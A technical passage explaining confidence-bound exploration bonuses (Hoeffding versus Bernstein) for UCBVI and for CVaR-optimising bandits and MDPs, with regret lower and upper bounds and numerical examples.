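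### The Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities

To set a bonus, the learner needs to know how far an average of n samples is likely to be from the true mean. Suppose the samples are independent, lie between 0 and B, and have variance v. Each of these bounds holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Hoeffding: error ≤ B · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )
- Bernstein: error ≤ √( 2v · log(4/δ) / n ) + 2B · log(4/δ) / (3n)

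The Hoeffding bound uses only the range B. In the Bernstein bound, the range appears only in the second term, which shrinks like 1/n. Once n is large, the first term dominates, and it is small if the samples vary little.

Suppose the learner is estimating the risky arm's failure probability of 0.05. Each sample is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so B = 1 and v = 0.0475. With δ = 0.01, the bounds are:

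| Pulls | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.0079 |

The Bernstein bound is looser at first, but ends up at about half the Hoeffding bound.

A learner does not know the true variance, so Chen and colleagues also give an "empirical" Bernstein inequality, which uses the sample variance instead. It replaces n with n − 1 and the 2 in the second term with a 7. The second term is essential here because if ten pulls of the risky arm all pay 1, the sample variance is zero, but the learner can't yet conclude that the arm never fails.

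### UCBVI: bonuses for the expected return

Learning algorithms for MDPs had long used optimism when Azar and colleagues refined it in UCBVI, short for "upper confidence bound value iteration". The objective is the expected return. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the learner knows the reward function, but it does not know the transition probabilities, which are the same at every step. Before each episode, the algorithm:

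1. estimates the transition probabilities from its counts;
2. works backwards from the last step, as in ordinary dynamic programming, but adds a bonus to the value of every action in every state;
3. plays the action with the highest resulting value at each step of the episode.

Because each state's value is computed from the values of the states that follow it, a bonus in a rarely visited state also raises the value of the actions that lead there. The learner therefore plans multi-step routes to states where it has little data, which random actions would seldom reach.

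The proof of optimism also works backwards. If the estimated values at step h + 1 are at least the true optimal values, the values at step h can be too low only because of errors in the transition probabilities. The bonus has to cover the effect of these errors on just one average, the expected optimal value of the next state. An earlier algorithm, UCRL2, instead built a confidence region for all S transition probabilities, and its regret bound grew in proportion to S. Azar and colleagues reduced this factor to √S.

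The **Hoeffding bonus** is proportional to the range of the total future reward. That total is at most H, so the bonus is about H/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has taken a given action in a given state. (This and the formulas below omit constants and logarithms.) Let T = KH be the total number of *steps*. Adding up the bonuses as for the bandit, with SA state-action pairs in place of A arms, gives regret of order H√(SAT).

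**The Bernstein bonus.** The main term is now √(v/N), where v is the variance of the next state's estimated value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these terms is at most

√(sum of all the variances) × √(sum of all the 1/N).

The second sum is only about SA, up to a logarithm. The improvement comes from the first sum. Each transition changes the expected return by some amount, and these changes are uncorrelated and add up to the difference between the actual return and its mean. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of the return, which is at most H² per episode. Bounding each of the H variances separately would allow H³, since a single variance can be of order H². Over K episodes the first sum is about KH² = HT, and the regret is of order √(HSAT).

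The Bernstein bound improves on the Hoeffding bound by a factor of √H and matches a known lower bound, so no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. If we divide all rewards by H, so that the return lies between 0 and 1, the Bernstein bound becomes √(SAK), which doesn't depend on H, and the Hoeffding bound becomes √(HSAK).

The Bernstein bonus needs one more correction because the learner computes the variance from its own optimistic values, which can vary less than the true ones. At the start, for example, every state has the maximum value, so the computed variance is zero. Azar and colleagues add a third term to correct for this. Chen and colleagues use a simpler bonus that omits the third term and relies on large enough constants in the first two.

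If the transition probabilities can differ from step to step, the learner has H times as many of them to estimate, and both bounds grow by another factor of √H. The Bernstein bound is then H√(SAT), which is the same as the Hoeffding bound when the probabilities are fixed. Anyone comparing bounds from different papers therefore has to check this assumption as well as the scale of the rewards. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that in this setting too, the Bernstein bonus gives a bound smaller by a factor of √H than the Hoeffding bonus does.

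These rates describe only the leading term. Both bounds also contain a term of order H²S²A, which comes from using estimated values in place of the true ones. The leading term of the Bernstein bound dominates only when T is at least about H³S³A. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, that is 32 million steps, or 3.2 million episodes. For the Hoeffding bound, *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) gives a threshold of about H²S³A, correcting a smaller figure in the original theorem. These thresholds omit constants. With the original constants, the Bernstein bound in this example exceeds HK, the worst possible regret, until K reaches tens of billions.

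A later algorithm, MVP, removes the waiting period in theory. It re-estimates the transition probabilities only when some count reaches a power of two, and its regret has the optimal order for every K (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). In practice, its large constants make it perform worse. Drago and colleagues compared the algorithms on small random MDPs with three states and three actions, over up to a million episodes, and UCBVI with a Bernstein bonus had far lower regret than MVP or the Hoeffding version. In RiverSwim, a test problem where the agent must keep swimming against a current to reach the best reward, they nearly halved the Bernstein version's regret just by tightening its constants.

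### The sign of the bonus for CVaR

UCBVI adds its bonus, but Wang and colleagues subtract theirs and call the result a "pessimistic estimate". Their learner is still optimistic about CVaR, because they subtract the bonus from the estimated expected shortfall. The threshold formula for CVaR divides the shortfall by tau and subtracts the result from b, so a lower shortfall estimate gives a higher CVaR estimate. "Pessimistic" here means that the estimate is probably at or below the true value, whereas in everyday language a low estimate of shortfall would be optimistic, since shortfall is bad.

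Suppose the learner has pulled the risky arm 20 times and seen two zeros, and its bonus is 0.06 (a number chosen only for illustration). With tau = 0.1 and the threshold at b = 1, the options are:

| | Expected shortfall | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Estimate with no bonus | 0.10 | 0 |
| Bonus subtracted from shortfall | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Bonus added to shortfall | 0.16 | −0.6 |

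Only the learner that subtracts the bonus gives the risky arm a value above the safe arm's 0.3. Adding the bonus gives the risky arm a lower value than using no bonus. The CVaR formula divides by tau, so a bonus of 0.06 changes the CVaR by 0.6, and the size of the bonus matters more when tau is small.

Wang and colleagues show that the shortfall estimate needs to be at or below the true shortfall only at the arm's best threshold, not at every threshold. The formula then gives at least the true CVaR at that threshold, and taking the maximum over b cannot lower it. The estimated CVaR is therefore high enough, but low regret also requires that it not be much too high, so their proof separately bounds the error in the estimated CVaR of the arms that the learner pulls.

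In longer episodes, the same rule applies to the budget method, whose value function is the smallest achievable expected shortfall. Bonuses make unfamiliar actions more attractive in both UCBVI and the CVaR learner, but UCBVI adds them to a value it maximises, while the CVaR learner subtracts them from a cost it minimises.

Pessimism about the *return* has the opposite effect. A learner that subtracts the bonus from an arm's estimated value avoids the arms it knows least about, so it never collects the data that would shrink their bonuses. Suppose the learner knows that the safe arm always returns 0.3. Even if the risky arm's first pull returns 1, one pull is too little evidence to rule out a CVaR near 0, so the pessimistic learner goes back to the safe arm and stays there, with a regret of 0.2 per episode. Banihashem and colleagues prove a similar result for average reward. When the two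 arms are close, a learner with any degree of pessimism gets stuck on the worse one with a probability at least of the same order as their bound for a greedy learner.

A risk-averse learner can still be optimistic, because the objective and the bonus deal with different kinds of uncertainty. CVaR penalises an arm for bad outcomes that would still happen if the learner knew the arm's distribution exactly. The bonus reflects the learner's uncertainty about that distribution, and more data can reduce this uncertainty. If the learner can't collect more data, it no longer has this reason to be optimistic, and Chi and colleagues instead subtract the same kind of Bernstein term from the estimated value.

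## How does a smaller tau make a one-step problem harder, and which bonus matches the limit?

A small tau magnifies errors in the estimated shortfall, and Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this completely. For every algorithm there is a bandit problem with A arms on which its CVaR regret over K episodes is at least of order √(AK/tau). Their algorithm, Bernstein-UCB, comes within logarithmic factors of that limit. Both results assume rewards between 0 and 1. Because an episode has only one step, bounding the reward per step is the same as bounding the whole return.

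### Two arms that are hard to tell apart

If an arm pays 0 with probability tau and 1 otherwise, the worst tau fraction of its outcomes is all zeros, so its CVaR is 0. A slightly better arm pays 0 with probability tau − ε. Its worst tau fraction includes outcomes of 1 with total probability ε, so its CVaR is ε/tau. With tau = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the arms pay 0 in 5% and 4% of pulls, and their CVaRs are 0 and 0.2.

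The learner can tell these arms apart only by their failure rates. After n pulls, an observed failure rate has a standard error of about √(tau/n), so detecting a difference of ε takes about tau/ε² pulls. Since the CVaR gap is Δ = ε/tau, this equals 1/(tau·Δ²). Detecting a gap of Δ in the mean takes at most about 1/Δ² pulls. CVaR needs the extra factor of 1/tau because, on average, only a fraction tau of the pulls land in the part of the distribution that determines it.

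In the example, shrinking the standard error to half the difference in failure rates takes 1,900 pulls of an arm. Two arms that succeed 40% and 60% of the time have means that also differ by 0.2, but shrinking the standard error to half that difference takes only 24 pulls. If tau is 0.025 instead, failure rates of 2.5% and 2% again give CVaRs of 0 and 0.2, and the learner needs 3,900 pulls.

### From two arms to a lower bound

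To turn this into a statement about every algorithm, Wang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one pull provides, on average, for one distribution over another. For the two arms above it is

tau · log(tau/(tau − ε)) + (1 − tau) · log((1 − tau)/(1 − tau + ε)),

which is at most 2ε²/tau when tau is below 1/2 and ε is not too close to tau. The evidence per pull therefore shrinks like ε², while the CVaR gap shrinks only like ε.

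We run an arbitrary fixed algorithm in a world where arm 1 fails with probability tau − ε and every other arm fails with probability tau. Arm 1 is the best, and each pull of another arm adds ε/tau to the regret. The other A − 1 arms share at most K pulls, so at least one of them, arm i, is pulled at most K/(A − 1) times on average.

A second world is identical except that arm i fails with probability tau − 2ε. Arm i is now the best, and each pull of arm 1 adds ε/tau to the regret. An algorithm that pulls arm 1 in at most half of the episodes has a regret of at least Kε/(2·tau) in the original world, and one that pulls it in more than half has at least that much regret in the second world. An algorithm can keep its regret below this level in both worlds only if it can tell them apart, and only its pulls of arm i provide evidence.

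Arm i's failure probability differs by 2ε between the worlds, so each pull contributes a divergence of at most 8ε²/tau, and the total is at most 8Kε²/((A − 1)·tau). Wang and colleagues choose ε so that this equals 1:

ε = √( (A − 1) · tau / (8K) ).

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then says that the probabilities of the two mistakes add up to at least 1/(2e). The expected regrets in the two worlds therefore sum to at least Kε/(4e·tau), and the larger is at least half of that. Substituting ε gives

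expected CVaR regret ≥ (1/(24e)) · √( (A − 1)K / tau ).

With ten arms, tau = 0.05 and K = 100,000, the arms in the proof differ by 0.00075 in failure probability and 0.015 in CVaR, and the lower bound on regret is 65. The constant in the bound is small, but its scaling with tau matters more. Dividing tau by four doubles the bound. For the mean, the corresponding lower bound is of order √(AK) and does not depend on tau.

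The argument works only if 2ε stays clearly below tau, and K ≥ (A − 1)/tau is enough to ensure that. At that point the learner has pulled each arm about 1/tau times and seen about one failure from each. The printed theorem requires only K ≥ √((A − 1)/(8·tau)), which can't be right. With ten arms and a tau of one in a million, it would allow a regret of nearly 1,500 after K = 1,061 episodes, even though each episode can add at most 1. Wang and colleagues also extend the bound to MDPs by treating each sequence of actions as an arm.

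### Bernstein-UCB

To match the limit, a learner needs a bonus that reflects how little the shortfall varies when tau is small. In each episode, Bernstein-UCB does the following, where N is the number of times it has pulled the arm in question:

1. For each arm and each threshold b, it averages the shortfalls (b − r)+ over the rewards r seen so far.
2. It subtracts the bonus √(2·tau·log(AK/δ)/N) + log(AK/δ)/N.
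3. It puts the result into the CVaR formula in place of the expected shortfall and maximises over b between 0 and 1.
4. It pulls the arm with the highest value.

The bonus is the same for every threshold b, so an arm's value is the CVaR of its observed rewards plus the bonus divided by tau. The tau-quantile of the observed rewards is always a best threshold, so it can be found by sorting them, without the numerical search that Wang and colleagues suggest.

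The tau inside the square root replaces the variance in Bernstein's inequality. At b = q, where q is the arm's true tau-quantile, the shortfall is positive only when the reward is below q, which by the definition of the quantile happens with probability at most tau. The shortfall never exceeds 1, so its expected square, and hence its variance, is at most tau. The learner therefore does not need to estimate the variance.

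This would not work at every threshold. If an arm pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and tau = 0.05, the tau-quantile is 0, but at the threshold b = 1 the shortfall has variance 0.25, five times tau. For optimism about CVaR, however, the bonus only has to be large enough at a best threshold, such as q.

The table shows the correction to CVaR, after division by tau, for tau = 0.05. It uses 10 for the logarithm, although the actual value would be at least 11.5 in a run of 100,000 episodes.

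| Pulls of the arm | Bernstein-UCB | Hoeffding bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.065 | 0.141 |

For large N, the Hoeffding correction is 1/(2√tau) times the variance-based one, which is about 2.2 times at tau = 0.05 and 5 times at tau = 0.01. The main terms are equal at tau = 0.25. Above that, the Hoeffding bonus is smaller, because a variable between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so a variance bound of tau is looser than necessary.

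### The upper bound

Since the values are optimistic, the regret in each episode is at most the played arm's value minus its true CVaR. This difference has two parts: the bonus divided by tau, and the error in the CVaR of the observed rewards. Wang and colleagues had to prove a new inequality for the error, because earlier proofs required continuous rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, once N is at least 25·log(2/δ), the error is at most

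√( 3·log(2/δ) / (N·tau) ) + 15·log(2/δ) / (N·tau).

In the proof, each reward is generated by drawing a level U uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the arm's quantile at that level. Low levels give low rewards, so the worst tau fraction of the observed rewards comes from the lowest tau fraction of the drawn levels. If the cut-off between these levels and the rest fell exactly at tau, the ordinary Bernstein inequality would complete the proof. The actual cut-off misses tau by about √(tau/N), which changes the CVaR by at most about 1/√(tau·N), the same order as the main term. The proof also covers reward distributions with atoms, because the levels are continuous even when the rewards are not.

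Adding up both parts over all episodes, with L = log(AK/δ), gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every reward distribution between 0 and 1:

CVaR regret ≤ 4·√(AK/tau)·L + 16·A·L²/tau.

The leading term depends on A, K and tau in the same way as the lower bound. With a Hoeffding bonus, the same argument gives √(AK)/tau, which is about 4.5 times as large at tau = 0.05, ignoring constants.

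The upper and lower bounds match in how they scale with tau, but their constants differ widely. The lower bound has a constant of about 0.015, whereas the upper bound has 4L, with L often around 20. With ten arms, tau = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the upper bound exceeds K, the largest possible regret, until K reaches about four million, so it gives no useful number for a short experiment.

### CVaR-UCB: shifting the whole distribution

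Tamkin and colleagues proposed two algorithms for CVaR bandits in 2019. One of them, CVaR-UCB, uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed fraction of rewards at or below x is within c = √(log(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true probability for every x at once. CVaR-UCB moves probability c from the lowest observed rewards to the highest possible reward, then computes the CVaR of the altered distribution. When this bound holds, the result is at least the true CVaR, whether or not the rewards have atoms.

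*A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) gives the original regret bound. An arm whose CVaR is Δ below the best arm's contributes about 4·log(K)/(tau²·Δ) to the regret. For worst-case gaps, the total is about √(AK·log K)/tau, which has the same 1/tau dependence as the Hoeffding bonus.

On many arms the algorithm does better than this bound guarantees. If the rewards near the bottom of the distribution are close together, moving probability away from the lowest ones changes the CVaR little. Liang and Luo prove a bound that accounts for this by multiplying an arm's contribution by the square of the distance from the lowest possible reward to a quantile slightly above the tau-quantile. If an arm's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, tau is 0.05 and the gap is 0.04, this distance is about 0.076, and the new bound is smaller by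 a factor of about 170. For the arms in the lower-bound proof, that quantile is 1, so the distance is 1 and the bound does not improve.

The size of the optimistic correction shows the same trade-off. With tau = 0.05, 100,000 pulls and the logarithm again set to 10, c is about 0.0071. Bernstein-UCB then gives every arm a correction of 0.065, even an arm whose reward has been 0.3 every time. CVaR-UCB gives a correction of 0.141, about twice as large, to an arm whose reward is 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise. For an arm with evenly spread rewards, its correction is only 0.007, about a ninth of Bernstein-UCB's. The advantage of Bernstein-UCB is a guarantee for the hardest problems, and Wang and colleagues say that CVaR-UCB may work better in practice if tau is not close to 0.

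Thompson sampling is an alternative to bonuses. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) develops algorithms that draw a random, plausible reward distribution for each arm and pull the arm whose draw has the best CVaR. Liang and Luo credit this work with the first asymptotically optimal algorithm for CVaR bandits with bounded rewards, meaning that on any fixed problem its regret eventually grows as slowly as possible. They add that CVaR-UCB needs less time and memory. *Pareto Optimal Risk-Agnostic Distributional Bandits with Heavy-Tail Rewards* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of result to unbounded rewards. For a family of risk measures that change smoothly with the distribution, it proves lower bounds that depend explicitly on the gaps between arms and gives a confidence-bound algorithm that matches them asymptotically.

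### Brown-UCB and the 1/N term

The other algorithm from 2019, Brown-UCB, adds a bonus to the observed CVaR, as Bernstein-UCB does. The bonus comes from Brown's 2007 paper *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, but later papers disagree about its size. Wang and colleagues give the bonus on the shortfall as √(5·tau·log(3/δ)/N), which leads to the optimal dependence on tau. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* analyses a version that adds a multiple of 1/(tau·√N) to the CVaR, and finds regret of the same order as CVaR-UCB's.

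The disagreement probably arises because Brown proved different inequalities for overestimates and underestimates. Torossian, Garivier and Picheny (2019), in *X-Armed Bandits*, state both. In terms of returns, the observed CVaR can be too high by an amount of order 1/√(tau·N) and too low by one of order 1/(tau·√N). An optimistic bonus has to cover estimates that are too low, so Brown's results directly support only the larger bonus. Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, notes that the inequality with the better dependence on tau also requires a continuous distribution.

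Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the smaller bonus does not guarantee optimism when rewards have atoms, and that a general proof needs the log(AK/δ)/N term in their own bonus. Suppose tau = 0.01 and an arm pays 0 with probability 0.009 and 1 otherwise. Its reward then falls short of b = 1 by 0.009 on average. If the first pull pays 0, the estimated shortfall is 1, which is too high by 0.991. With δ = 0.005, Brown-UCB's smaller bonus is only 0.57, so the error exceeds the bonus with probability 0.009, nearly twice δ. A square-root term covers the typical spread of an average, but not a rare zero reward in a very small sample. The 1/N term adds at least 5.3 here, which is more than any possible error.

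But overestimating the shortfall does not necessarily make the arm's value too low. In this example, the bonus divided by tau adds 57 to the arm's value, while the arm's true CVaR is 0.1. More generally, the observed CVaR is never negative and the true CVaR never exceeds 1, so Brown-UCB can be insufficiently optimistic only when its bonus divided by tau is below 1, which requires N > 5·log(3/δ)/tau. With that many pulls, Bernstein's inequality shows that the square-root bonus alone covers the error with probability at least 1 − δ, with or without atoms. For rewards between 0 and 1, atoms are therefore a problem for the original proof of optimism but not for the algorithm. The 1/N term makes the proof work for every N without this extra step.

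### Arms ranked by their quantile

If the learner ranks arms by the tau-quantile itself, it can build a confidence bound by counting. For a continuous distribution, each reward is at or below the true tau-quantile with probability exactly tau, so the number of such rewards behaves like the number of heads from a biased coin. If the fraction of heads is within some margin of tau, the true quantile lies between the observed quantiles at levels tau minus the margin and tau plus the margin. Torossian and colleagues compute the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, from Bernstein's inequality with variance tau(1 − tau), and from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the tightest bound of the three. With tau = 0.05, 1,000 pulls and the logarithm set to 10, the confidence bounds are the observed quantiles at these levels:

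| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | none | 0.121 |
| Bernstein | 0.016 | 0.084 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.022 | 0.084 |

After 1,000 pulls, the Hoeffding margin is 0.071. Subtracting it from 0.05 gives a negative level, so the learner's only lower bound is still the lowest possible reward.

Torossian and colleagues tested these bounds on a problem with a continuous range of options, where the learner takes a fixed number of samples and then recommends one option. To recommend an option whose 0.9-quantile was within about 0.0001 of the best, the learner needed 15,000 samples with Hoeffding's bound and 5,000 with the Kullback–Leibler bound. For the 0.1-quantile, it needed 15,000 with Bernstein's bound and 10,000 with the Kullback–Leibler bound. These results concern only the final recommendation, so they do not bound the regret during learning.

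How much a given margin matters depends on the density of rewards near the quantile. If few rewards fall there, moving from level 0.05 to level 0.084 can change the quantile a lot. Tran-Thanh and Yu (2018), in *Functional Bandits*, use a classical result that the variance of the observed quantile after N pulls is about

tau(1 − tau) / (N · density²).

A smaller tau therefore does not always make the problem harder. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1 everywhere, and the standard error is 0.22/√N for the 0.05-quantile against 0.5/√N for the median. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the density is much lower in the tail than at the median, so the 0.05-quantile has the larger standard error, 2.1/√N against 1.25/√N.

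Tran-Thanh and Yu apply this to finding the arm with the best value-at-risk within a fixed budget of pulls. In each round, their algorithm pulls every remaining arm equally often, then drops those with the worst estimates. Like Torossian and colleagues, they judge only the final choice, and they assume each arm has a smooth density.

Without some assumption of this kind, the quantile problem can be impossible to learn at any useful rate. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 with probability either tau + ε or tau − ε, and 1 otherwise. The uncertain arm's tau-quantile is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so choosing the wrong arm adds 0.5 to the regret per episode either way. Telling the cases apart takes about tau/ε² pulls. If ε is about √(tau/K), the learner can't do this reliably within K episodes, and its quantile regret is proportional to K. With tau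 = 0.05 and a million episodes, the two probabilities of a zero reward would be about 4.98% and 5.02%.

The CVaR lower bound uses almost the same arms, but their CVaR gap shrinks with ε, so choosing the wrong arm adds little regret when the arms are hard to tell apart. A quantile gap can stay large however small ε is. No regret bound of order √K can therefore hold for the quantile across all reward distributions, and the bound that Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove for MDPs includes a problem-dependent term.

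Bounds on quantile regret are possible when the distributions are well behaved. Du and Xu (2026), in *Conformal-Style Quantile Analyses for Stochastic Bandits*, study *upper* quantiles, such as the 0.95-quantile, which suit a learner looking for arms with exceptionally good outcomes. Their algorithm, ACP-UCB1, scores each arm by adding three quantities:

- the observed upper quantile;
- a correction borrowed from conformal prediction, a method that adjusts a predicted range so that it contains new observations at a chosen rate;
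- a bonus of β·√(log t/N), where t is the current episode and β is a constant.

If an arm's upper quantile is Δ below the best arm's, that arm contributes at most about 4β²·log(K)/Δ to the regret. So the regret grows only logarithmically with K on any fixed problem that meets the assumptions.

The constant β must be at least 64 divided by the minimum density near the relevant quantiles. If that density is 1, the contribution is about 16,000·log(K)/Δ. With one inferior arm and Δ = 0.1, the bound exceeds the regret of always pulling that arm unless K is above about 28 million. The theorem also requires continuous rewards, so it does not apply to arms whose rewards take only a few distinct values.

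## How does the Bernstein bonus work over many steps?

In a one-step problem, every pull of an arm gives the learner a sample of that arm's return. With longer episodes, there are far too many policies to sample each one, so the learner instead estimates the transition probabilities, which all policies share, and computes return distributions from them. An error in one probability then affects the estimates for every earlier step, so a regret proof has to bound the accumulated error.

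### Optimism through an imaginary state

Bastani and colleagues proved the first regret bound for CVaR in MDPs. Their theorem covers weighted averages of quantiles where the cumulative weight G rises at a limited rate. For CVaR, that limit is 1/tau. In their setting, the transition probabilities and rewards are both unknown.

An imaginary state makes the learner optimistic. It pays the maximum reward at every step, and the learner never leaves it. After N visits to a state-action pair, the learner lowers the estimated probability of each real next state by √(log(6SAK/δ)/(2N)), stopping at zero, and gives the removed probability to the imaginary state. It also shifts the estimated reward distributions upwards. When the learner plans in this altered MDP, poorly explored actions seem likely to lead to the imaginary state, so it favours them.

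Moving probability to the best possible outcome can't lower any quantile of the return, so the same construction is optimistic for every objective in the class. But it is wasteful when there are many states. Suppose an action leads to each of 20 states with probability 0.05, and the logarithm is 10. After 1,000 visits the margin is 0.071, which is larger than each of the 20 probabilities, so all of them drop to zero and the altered MDP sends the agent to the imaginary state with certainty. That probability falls to one half only after 8,000 visits. In general, the learner moves up to S/√N of probability, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the bonus in UCBVI is of order 1/√N when the return lies between 0 and 1.

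To turn errors in the estimated distribution into errors in the objective, Bastani and colleagues rewrite the objective. If F(x) is the probability that the return is at most x, then

objective = H − ∫ G(F(x)) dx, with x running from 0 to H.

If F is off by at most ε everywhere and G rises at a rate of at most 1/tau, the objective is off by at most H·ε/tau. This step fails for a pure quantile because its G jumps at tau, so a tiny error in F can change the objective by a large amount. The imaginary state would still make the learner optimistic about the quantile, but nothing would limit how far the estimate could exceed the true value.

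With rewards of up to 1 per step, the CVaR regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(4/tau) · H^(3/2) · S · √(5SAK · log(4SAK/δ)).

Dividing by H to normalise the return leaves a bound of order (1/tau)·√(S³AHK). (The paper's introduction quotes a looser version, with H² and A in place of H^(3/2) and √A.)

Bastani and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a frozen lake, where an agent that steps onto ice slips with probability 0.1 and may fall into a hole. Four paths of equal length offer different rewards, and a fall pays nothing. The means and CVaRs below follow from the published success probabilities:

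| Reward at the end | Chance of success | Mean | CVaR, tau = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.729 | 4.37 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At tau = 0.33, their algorithm settled on the best policy within 40 episodes. UCBVI did not, because it maximises the mean, and the table shows that the path with the best mean falls 0.62 short of the best CVaR in every episode. A learner that maximised CVaR without optimism did worse than UCBVI. Across the risk levels they tried, smaller values of tau tended to slow their algorithm.

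### CVaR-UCBVI, line by line

Bastani and colleagues suggested that a more careful analysis, like the one in UCBVI, could remove the extra factor of S. Wang and colleagues did this with CVaR-UCBVI, which applies UCBVI to the augmented MDP of states and budgets. They assume the learner knows the reward distribution of every state and action and must learn only the transition probabilities, which are the same at every step. The return lies between 0 and 1.

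Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each state and action, it divides the number of moves to each next state by N, the number of times it has taken that action there. This gives the estimated transition probabilities.
2. It sets the estimated shortfall after the last step to max(b, 0) for every state and every budget b.
3. Working backwards, it computes for every state s, budget b and action a the average estimated shortfall at (s′, b − r), using the estimated probabilities for the next state s′ and the known distribution for the reward r. It then subtracts the bonus.
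4. It records the action with the lowest result and stores that result as the estimated shortfall V̂(s, b), or zero if the result is negative.
5. It picks the starting budget b that maximises b − V̂(b)/tau, where V̂(b) is the estimate at the initial state.

At each step of the episode, the agent looks up the recorded action for its current state and budget, takes that action, and subtracts the reward from the budget. The environment is unchanged, since the budget is only a number the agent tracks.

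An action that the agent has never tried gets an estimated shortfall of zero, the lowest possible value. In the first episode this applies to every action, so V̂ is zero for every budget. The algorithm therefore starts with a budget of 1 and estimates that it can achieve a CVaR of 1. As the agent collects data, the estimated shortfalls rise towards their true values and the estimated CVaR falls.

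### The Hoeffding bonus

The simpler of the two bonuses in CVaR-UCBVI is √(L/N), where L = log(HSAK/δ). It does not depend on the budget, even though the algorithm plans over pairs of states and budgets.

This is possible because the learner already knows how the budget changes. It only has to learn the next-state probabilities, which don't depend on the budget, so a visit to a state with a budget of 0.9 is just as informative about what happens there with a budget of 0.2. If the learner kept separate counts for each of 1,000 budgets, the MDP would effectively have 1,000 times as many states, and the factor √S in the regret bound would grow by a factor of about 32.

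The bonus must cover the error at every budget at once, but this makes it only slightly larger. Changing the budget by some amount changes the optimal expected shortfall by at most that amount. An error bound that holds on a fine grid of budgets therefore nearly holds between grid points, and the bonus depends on the number of grid points only through its logarithm.

With this bonus, Wang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

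CVaR regret ≤ (4e/tau) · √(SAHK) · L + (10e/tau) · S²AH · L².

The leading term is smaller than that of Bastani and colleagues by a factor of S.

### The three parts of the Bernstein bonus

The Bernstein bonus replaces the range of the shortfall with its variance. The algorithm now keeps two estimates for every state and budget. The lower estimate is V̂, as before. The upper estimate follows the same recursion with the same actions, but adds the bonus instead of subtracting it and never exceeds 1. The bonus for action a in state s with budget b is the sum of

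- √(2·v·L/N), where v is the variance, over the estimated next states, of the lower estimate at the next step;
- √(2·g·L/N), where g is the average squared gap between the upper and lower estimates at the next step;
- L/N.

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the *optimal* expected shortfall at the next step, which the learner doesn't know. The variance v is computed from the lower estimate instead and can be much too small, as can the variance computed from the optimistic values in UCBVI.

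The gap term corrects for this. The standard deviation of the optimal shortfall is at most that of the lower estimate plus that of their difference. Since the optimal shortfall lies between the lower and upper estimates, the standard deviation of the difference is at most √g. For unexplored next states the gap is 1 and the gap term is √(2L/N), slightly larger than a Hoeffding bonus, but the term shrinks as the estimates converge. The L/N term covers rare transitions that have not yet appeared in the data, as the 1/N term did for rare zero rewards in the bandit.

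Unlike the Hoeffding bonus, this one depends on the budget, because the variance does. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.05 to a state that pays nothing more, and otherwise to a state that pays enough to use up the budget. The shortfall is then b with probability 0.05 and zero otherwise, with variance 0.0475·b². After 1,000 visits, with L = 10, and once the gap has become negligible, the bonuses are:

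| Budget left | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

With no budget left, the shortfall is zero whichever state comes next, so errors in the transition probabilities no longer matter.

### From shortfall to regret

The proof first shows that V̂ is pessimistic, meaning that it never exceeds V*, the smallest achievable expected shortfall. As with UCBVI, the proof uses induction backwards from the last step, and the bonus covers the error in the average of V* caused by errors in the estimated transition probabilities. For the Bernstein bonus, the same induction must also show that the upper estimate never falls below V*, because the bonus at each step depends on both estimates at the next step.

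Let b* be the best starting budget and b̂ the one the algorithm chose, and let V(b̂) be the true expected shortfall of the policy it plays. Then

best CVaR = b* − V*(b*)/tau ≤ b* − V̂(b*)/tau ≤ b̂ − V̂(b̂)/tau.

The first inequality is pessimism, and the second holds because b̂ maximises the last expression. The CVaR of the policy played is a maximum over all thresholds, so it is at least its value at one of them:

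CVaR of the policy played ≥ b̂ − V(b̂)/tau.

Subtracting, the two copies of b̂ cancel:

regret in one episode ≤ (1/tau) · (V(b̂) − V̂(b̂)).

The difference in brackets is the value-estimation width, or how far the learner underestimated the expected shortfall of its own policy. The argument holds even if b̂ is far from the tau-quantile of that policy's return. If the learner underestimates the shortfall by 0.01 and tau is 0.05, it loses at most 0.2 of CVaR in that episode.

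### The simulation lemma

The next step is to bound the width by the bonuses along the trajectory. Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas, because they compare a policy's value in an estimated model with its value in the real environment. Wang and colleagues prove one for the augmented MDP.

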